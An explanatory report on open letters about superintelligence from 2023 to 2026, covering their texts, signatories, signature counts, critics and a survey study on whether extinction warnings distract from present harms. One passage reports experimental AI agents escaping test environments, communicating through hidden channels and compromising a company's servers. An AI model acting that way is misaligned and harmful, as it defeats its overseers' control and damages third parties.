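# Open letters on superintelligence, the governance questions they raise, and where economists stand

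## What superintelligence means and what the open letters ask

Since 2023, AI researchers, economists, public figures and employees of AI companies have signed a series of open letters about artificial intelligence (AI) that could surpass human abilities. The letters are not legally binding, so their influence depends on who signs and exactly what they agree to. Different letters have asked for a six-month pause in training the largest systems, a prohibition on superintelligence, an international agreement on forbidden uses of AI, preparation for economic upheaval, and tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary.

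### The main terms

Superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, and it organised two of the most widely signed letters. There is no system that researchers agree is superintelligent. A chess program that beats every human player is not, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would be a single system that beats the best mathematicians at finding proofs, the best lawyers at drafting contracts, and the best people at nearly every other task that involves thinking.

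Even the organisers have not kept to one definition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release for the same statement, sets the threshold at "most cognitive tasks". A system that outdid everyone at four-fifths of such tasks and lost to ordinary people at the rest would count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the statement. This discrepancy hints at the trouble a legislator would have in writing the term into law.

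Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. For example, it could fill a remote office job, learn the firm's bookkeeping, and later move to customer complaints or software about as well as a capable person. Definitions vary here too. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes AGI as competitive with "humanity's best at almost any task", which is close to superintelligence.

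A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A limit defined by a specific model soon becomes outdated. In March 2023, FLI proposed pausing the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models.

Many of the more recent signatories worry about recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) explains as AI doing a substantial share of the research and engineering that produces the models after it. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports some early, partial examples: Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, its own programming tool, and OpenAI used its Sol model to cut the cost of running its systems by 20%. Such work can speed up AI research without amounting to recursive self-improvement, since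 writing code and cutting costs are only part of creating a better model.

### How an organiser puts a letter together

The organiser, usually a non-profit or a small group of academics, drafts a text and shows it to a few experts. It then privately asks prominent people to sign, because a launch without known names attracts little coverage. Most of them see the text only after the wording is settled. Journalists receive it under embargo, agreeing not to publish before a set hour. On launch day the organiser puts the letter online and often opens a form that anyone can sign.

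Few people may take part in writing an open letter. FLI staff wrote the 2023 pause letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Signing therefore meant agreeing to a finished text, and FLI conceded in its FAQs that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

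The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) 22 March, a week before Kahn (2023) reported on it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. FLI dated its superintelligence statement 22 September 2025, a month before Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on 22 October. FLI probably spent the time between recruiting signatories privately.

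Pranksters also added false signatures to the pause letter after somebody shared it on social media before the embargo lifted. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* (2023) found the names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, near the top of the list. Altman's name made it look as though he wanted his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed that both signatures were fake.

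### How to read a signature count

Organisers now check signatures more carefully. The Future of Life Institute verifies an email address for every signature it publishes, filters for spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review each one. It labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their support in public. When a letter has tens of thousands of signatures, most have therefore had only the basic checks.

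Other organisers restrict who may sign. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), led by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, accepts individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and its team reviews each submission before publishing it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, is open only to employees of frontier AI companies. A copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Readers can look up the named signatories but have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones, who make up nearly a quarter of the list.

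These rules explain most of the difference in reported signature counts. Kahn reported more than 1,100 names on the pause letter in its first days, and FLI's counter later reached 31,810. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's launch announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported just over 200 signatories for the economists' statement of the same name. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the figure close to 2,000. Letters that restrict who can sign grow much less. The red lines call began with more than 200 people, according to the OECD, and has since passed 300. *Pacing the Frontier* went from 1,134 signatories to 1,324 in five days.

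Signature counts vary most for the superintelligence statement. Hardin's press release listed famous supporters "and hundreds of others". Soon after the launch, the AI commentator Zvi counted 32,214 signatories in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, reported more than 50,000. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of its letters shows 134,015. Neither of these last two figures is dated, but the lower one is probably older. All these numbers may have been correct at the time, but they measure different things, because FLI sought out the first few hundred signatories and the rest are mainly members of the public who signed through a web form.

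Nor can anyone add the letters together. Bengio alone signed at least five of those in the table below.

### Short texts and specific texts

An organiser who wants many signatures has a reason to keep a letter short, because each added clause gives someone grounds to refuse. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single sentence of 22 words. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and it names no policy. The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts worried about severe risks, so that those experts would find it easier to speak. *We Must Act Now* is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking* (2026), and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

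The superintelligence statement is so brief that people with different views could sign it, as the signatories' own comments show. Bengio wrote of what must happen "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all. Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the text he signed asks for a prohibition. A legislator who tried to draft a bill from those comments would not know whether to write a safety test or a permanent ban.

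The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement lacked any detail on how to carry out a moratorium. The writer of the economics newsletter Noahpinion answered a request to sign *We Must Act Now* with an essay on the fallacy of backing a measure merely because something must be done. The writer Scott Alexander answered Ball's objection by arguing that a statement of consensus gives people a motive to work out the details. Zvi similarly argued that establishing that most people reject a rush to superintelligence is useful in itself, before anyone proposes a particular measure. That seems right, but the hard work comes afterwards, and a large number of signatures cannot show that the signatories would support whatever measure results. Ball himself, as an OpenAI employee, is among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for work on the tools whose absence he had complained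 about.

Letters that make specific requests can also be unclear. The pause letter named a duration and a ceiling, but FLI still had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. Three weeks after the date on the letter, it published further proposals in a separate paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*. One way around the problem is therefore to gather signatures with a letter and give officials the details in a longer document.

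A letter from October 2026 makes more specific requests, which an official could start drafting from. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) reports that 463 experts from 34 countries asked developers to "air gap" AI models capable of cyberattacks, keeping them on machines with no connection to outside networks, until safer methods exist. The experts also want an international body to set containment standards, and compulsory reports to that body when containment fails.

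Length, however, is a poor guide to how specific a text is. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 34 principles, yet it united the conservative strategist Steve Bannon with progressives, labour unions and faith groups, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). A coalition can adopt many broad principles, such as keeping humans in charge, and lose few supporters. Deadlines, thresholds and enforcement powers probably drive supporters away, which would explain why so few of the letters contain them.

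### The main letters compared

What a letter can achieve also depends on whom it addresses. Most organisers write to governments or to AI companies. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), from former heads of government and scientists, addressed all governments. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter of their own, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the frontier companies to coordinate in pacing development.

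Company staff have written to their own employers. In June 2024, current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that employees are among the few people able to hold these firms to account, and that confidentiality agreements hinder them. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reproduces the passage. *Pacing the Frontier* appeals instead to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and support from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) covers the "misanthropic statement", whose signatories called Anthropic reckless just before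 it sold shares to the public.

A dash in the table marks missing information.

| Letter | Date | Organiser | Addressee | Request | Signatories at launch | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies; governments if a pause cannot come quickly | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,100 on 29 March 2023, per Kahn | 31,810, undated, per Future of Life Institute |
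| *Statement on AI Risk* | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Nobody in particular | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | – | – |
| *A Right to Warn* | June 2024 | Current and former AI company staff | AI companies | Let employees warn about risks | – | – |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 22 September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and others | Governments | Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 50 organisations, per OECD | Over 300 people and 90 organisations, undated |
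| *Statement on Superintelligence* | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody in particular | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Hundreds, per Hardin | 134,015, undated but no earlier than March 2026 |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | 4 March 2026 | Coalition including the Future of Life Institute | Nobody in particular | Adopt 34 principles for human control of AI | – | – |
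| The Elders' declaration | 27 March 2026 | The Elders | Governments | Regulate AI and widen the global dialogue on it | 16, per The Elders | 16 |
| *We Must Act Now* | 13 July 2026 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek, Tom Cunningham | Economists, policymakers, technology leaders | Study AI's economic effects and prepare institutions | Over 200, per Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Nearly 2,000 on 15 July 2026, per Axios |
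| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | AI company employees, with two non-profits | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134, per The Next Web | 1,324 on 2 August 2026, per Willison |
| State lawmakers' letter | 4 September 2026 | Sponsors of three state AI laws | Frontier developers | Work together to pace development | – | – |
| Scientists' letter on containment | October 2026 | – | AI developers and governments | Air-gap cyber-capable models; create a standards body; report failures | 463, per dpa-AFX | 463, October 2026 |
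| "Misanthropic statement" | November 2026 | – | The public | Reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company | At least 80, per The National | At least 80 on 18 November 2026 |

### AI capabilities in late 2026

In early December 2026, Zvi named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, which he judged more intelligent than its predecessors but worse for many practical uses. That week US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Zvi, who was waiting for the facts to become clearer, discussed the episode alongside a warning that AI will break things nobody had thought of. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported in November that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,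 believed he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, responded that "superintelligence is arriving". Claims like these deserve some skepticism because they come from people whose employers sell AI. The reports of security failures deserve less, because the companies had strong reasons to keep them quiet. dpa-AFX reported that in July more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) broke out of their test environments, exchanged messages through hidden channels and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported autonomous hacking incidents of their own.

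## The 2023 letters: a six-month pause and a sentence on extinction

The two best-known letters of 2023 came out in March and May. The first, from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to pause some of their work for at least six months. The second, from the Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence on extinction that did not call for a pause, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

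### The proposed pause

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on systems up to GPT-4's level could continue, so OpenAI could keep selling the model and other firms could keep building products on it.

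FLI called on the companies to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. The protocols, checked by independent auditors, were meant to make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard for a criminal conviction, and it is demanding for systems that, by FLI's account, not even their creators could understand or reliably control. FLI also wanted the companies to help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, watermark synthetic media, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

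OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that this point had arrived. As a precedent, FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, held after biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards. Scientists and government experts there prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest. FLI believed that the AI companies would like a pause too, but that each feared falling behind if it stopped alone.

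### What the companies did

No pause followed. Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had started his own AI company, xAI, by July (Fortune, 2023). In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained that no major company had committed to openness about its training data or revealed enough about its models' design for others to reduce the risks. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) acknowledged that the pause had not happened.

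Outsiders could not check whether any company trained a model above FLI's ceiling in those six months, because no US law then required companies to report their training runs. Sam Altman said that spring that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". If he was right, the company closest to the ceiling stayed below it for a while for its own reasons.

### Why people signed

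Few signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, along with nearly every early signatory from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where both were students. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions in response, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. The interviewees ranged from retired academics to company heads and came from five continents.

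"Almost none" of the contributors signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and more than a few thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and another signatory had not read all of it.

They all signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A manager who wanted to delay a product could point to it. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield put his hopes in regulators because he did not think a thousand signatures would change anything by themselves. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Albergotti that he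 had never expected an immediate pause either. He mainly wanted people to be able to discuss slowing down without fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers".

Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from were not mainly worried about extinction either. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few large companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of workers who screen violent content for online platforms. One exception was the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

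This was a class project without peer review, although Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, later published the students' summary. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after the letter, when the companies had shown no sign of stopping, so some signatories may have remembered their hopes as lower than they were. Still, these limitations don't easily explain why a signatory would disagree with almost every line. The number of signatures was very weak evidence of support for the pause itself.

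### Objections to the pause

*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that FLI's proposed ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while competitors, including companies whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. Musk's new company made self-interest a more plausible motive, though it does not prove why he signed. Fortune reported that BCS, a British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and said that it "played into the hands of bad actors".

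The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but it admitted in the same FAQs that the work it had planned for the pause would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These answers are difficult to reconcile, because a pause long enough to finish the new rules would also give rivals the time that FLI said they would not have.

Tegmark had a separate answer for people worried about China. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the US had, and would not want one of them to build a superintelligence that could overthrow the party. That is a good reason for governments to restrain their own companies, but it would not have reassured an American company deciding whether to stop training the following week.

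Critics also asked how anyone would know that the companies had stopped. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI's proxy, training computation, did not settle this, because OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. Tegmark pointed out that few companies make the necessary chips and that the largest data centres use enough power to be visible from space. But he expected AI to need far less hardware eventually, which would make monitoring chips and data centres less useful.

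The last difficulty was deciding when the pause should end. FLI asked for "at least" six months but did not say who would decide whether the safety protocols were good enough, or what would happen if they were not. Under those terms, a company could have resumed training after six months without achieving anything, and a government that imposed a moratorium could have kept it for years.

### The extinction statement

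The Center for AI Safety avoided these problems by not calling for a pause. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement had more than 350 signatories, according to Goudarzi (2023).

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, used the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war to make different points. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard too. He cited nuclear war as a shared danger that countries had cooperated to reduce. He also listed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe,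 according to Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023).

The sentence compares priorities without giving probabilities, so somebody who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside somebody who put it at 50%. The Center went further in its headline, describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". That claim is much harder to support, because governments know what pandemics and nuclear weapons have already done, whereas the case for extinction from AI rests on arguments about systems that do not yet exist.

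Hendrycks told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that he kept the statement short because the main message can get lost in a longer text and "people might object to small details". He hoped it would lead others to think about policies. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports that he also described it as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, because he thought many people shared these worries in private. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed just after leaving Google. He had avoided criticising any company while he worked there.

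Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the extinction statement, though none of them had signed the pause letter. No leader from Meta signed. Meyer thought the statement appealed to them largely because it lacked detail, since it made the technology sound powerful without limiting what its makers could do next. Altman had complained that FLI's letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but the new statement didn't call for a pause. A more charitable explanation is that he was worried. Earlier that year, as Fortune recalled, he had said the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". Both explanations may be true, and we can't tell from his signature because signing didn't require him to give anything up.

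### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics objected to both letters on the ground that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and a fourth co-author made the best-known version of this objection on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), three days after FLI's letter came out. FLI had cited their 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", as evidence.

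They accused FLI of ignoring exploited workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future. They argued that describing AI systems as "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust what chatbots write and to blame the software for harm instead of the companies that built it. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products do.

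DAIR overstated its case when it claimed that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed none of the present harms. FLI had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and DAIR welcomed its call for watermarking. The critics were right that FLI left out the workers and the data. FLI said in its FAQs that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and other current harms, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

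Other critics worried more about what officials would do. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said the pause letter distracted from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them.

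Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from the immediate harms of AI. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 from the US in the first, 1,500 each from the US and the UK in the second, and 4,800 from the US in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

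Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value corrects for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
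|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
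| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only the rating of its impact did, and only in the second study. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. It still deserves another test because the third study was not an exact repeat. Its participants rated every statement, while those in the second study rated only one from each category. Across all groups in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

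These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about governments. Participants can rate both dangers highly, but officials have limited time to divide between extinction and exploited workers. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to Nature, reports that existential risk had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street by late 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Answering that question would require comparing budgets, staff and legislative time before and after the letters.

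## The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition was narrower than the six-month pause FLI had proposed in 2023, but it could last much longer. Bloomberg published its story at one minute past midnight in Washington, probably when the embargo lifted. FLI's press release is now dated 27 March 2026 but describes the launch as happening "today", so people who cite it may date the launch five months too late.

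### The text

In a single sentence of 30 words, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Scientific consensus alone would therefore not be enough to lift the prohibition.

In a preamble, the Future of Life Institute welcomed AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, and warned that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It wanted to show how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". That phrase is weaker than the sentence people signed, since someone can oppose a rush to superintelligence without wanting to outlaw it.

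A company could have waited out the 2023 pause, but the 2025 prohibition has no end date. It applies only to superintelligence, which nobody has built. Zvi, who signed the statement, reads it as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, a company could keep improving a customer-service chatbot but might have to stop using thousands of AI agents to design their own successors.

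The conditions also put the burden of proof on developers. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, compared this to medicine in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball (Doom Debates, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 21 November 2025; transcript in The Cognitive Revolution, *Superintelligence*). A drug company must convince independent experts that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Tegmark complained that developers of a superintelligence face fewer rules in the US than sandwich makers.

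### Who signed and who did not

FLI had recruited people who rarely appear on the same list. When a journalist asked Tegmark what they had in common, he said they were all human. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

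The scientists who signed included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hinton was one of five Nobel laureates who had signed at the launch. The others were the physicists John Mather and Frank Wilczek, the anti-nuclear campaigner Beatrice Fihn, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has long argued that companies should build AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Eight laureates had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute sent out its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, probably around the end of October. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed, along with Peng Zhang, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

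The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign. A commentary reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse (2025) the day after the launch called the frontier labs "notably missing", though some of their staff did sign. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Elon Musk had signed the pause letter. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should sign this one too, because all three have said they want more time or a slower pace. The post calls their claim that companies could never coordinate "an awfully convenient belief".

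The executives had an obvious reason not to sign. The extinction statement left its signatories free to carry on as before, but this one called for prohibiting something that several of their companies were openly trying to build. An executive who signed would have had to explain to investors why the company was still pursuing it. The coalition's breadth is therefore good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but little evidence of whether the companies would accept a prohibition.

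The number of signatures rose quickly. On launch day, CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. FLI announced over 15,000 later that day. Its newsletter put the total at almost 65,000, although the headline suggested a different figure. That total is about nine-tenths of the 71,390 that the statement's website has shown.

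### Why they signed

FLI listed several dangers in its preamble, and the signatories' comments in Hardin's press release show they worried about different ones. Russell was concerned about extinction, and noted that the developers themselves thought there was a significant chance of it. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote about losing control. He did not want anyone to release a system that could be as lethal as humanity until its makers knew it could not escape. Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful technology, linked control to national security, arguing that neither the US nor China would win by building something it could not control.

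Others objected on moral grounds. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, wanted AI that "serves dignity and justice", and Moore called it immoral to create superintelligent machines. In his debate with Ball, Tegmark made the economic argument that once a machine could do every job, nobody could earn money by working, and people would depend on handouts from a government or a technology boss.

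The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the statement, complained that what the big companies really meant by superintelligence was products that "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". FLI defines the term very differently, and the proposed prohibition would not stop a company from building an addictive chatbot full of adverts.

These reasons would support different laws. Someone who fears extinction might accept superintelligence once scientists had learned to control it. Tegmark's economic worry would remain, because a perfectly controlled machine could do everyone's job for less. People who share that worry would have to rely on the requirement for public support to keep the prohibition in place.

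### Did they sign a ban?

Russell called the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. FLI used "ban" in its newsletter headline, and Tegmark told reporters that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions can be right, just as a rule against selling untested drugs bans a new drug until it has been through a successful trial. Russell's description fits if developers have a realistic chance of meeting the statement's conditions. If scientists never agree that superintelligence is safe, the prohibition is permanent in practice.

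Some signatories seem untroubled by that possibility. Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and preferred AI tools that people can control and use for specific problems, such as curing diseases.

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of superintelligence, signed the statement although he would have written a different one. Another signatory, commenting on Zvi's post, thought the prohibition should also cover AGI, or roughly human-level AI. The commenter argued that a company with AGI could make a superintelligence by adding hardware to speed up the system's thinking or by running many copies of it. Another reader replied that too few people yet agreed on stopping AGI for such a statement to be useful. That may be right about recruiting signatories, but the commenter identified a real weakness, because a prohibition that begins at superintelligence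 could leave regulators very little time to act between a permitted system and a forbidden one.

### Is superintelligence too speculative to prohibit?

The Trump administration had little sympathy for such warnings. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from FLI, reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. A week before the launch, the White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called FLI's statement a "Stop AI" letter, according to Zvi, although Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon.

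Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that proposals for a ban rest on speculation. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises his argument that today's systems are tools that already help researchers in medicine and climate science, and that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. The economist Tyler Cowen had also objected to the 2023 extinction statement. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, he called the word "extinction" the statement's first problem and predicted more backlash than agreement.

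Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a proposed international treaty, puts the objection most bluntly: "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But many countries have outlawed human reproductive cloning, even though nobody is known to have cloned a person. Cloning is much easier to define than superintelligence, however.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Billy Perrigo of TIME that machines will be in charge after people develop superintelligence, "whether it's soon or it takes a while." Zvi added that the sceptics had little to lose from a prohibition, because if superintelligence is decades away, banning it should barely affect the AI that companies build in the next few years.

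Zvi's argument works only if lawmakers can write a definition of superintelligence that does not cover useful systems. Ball doubted they could. He imagined a system that had solved every open problem in mathematics, was a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive, and was speeding up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be catastrophically dangerous. Yet a law against superintelligence might forbid it. He predicted that in practice officials would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

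Tegmark replied that the law did not have to define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. He cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Regulators make companies test for side effects of every kind, he said, rather than banning drugs that damage babies' limbs as a special category. He wrongly claimed that thalidomide affected over 100,000 American babies. The US regulator had refused to approve the drug, and most of the victims, perhaps 10,000 of them, were born in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because requiring approval before sale spared many American families.

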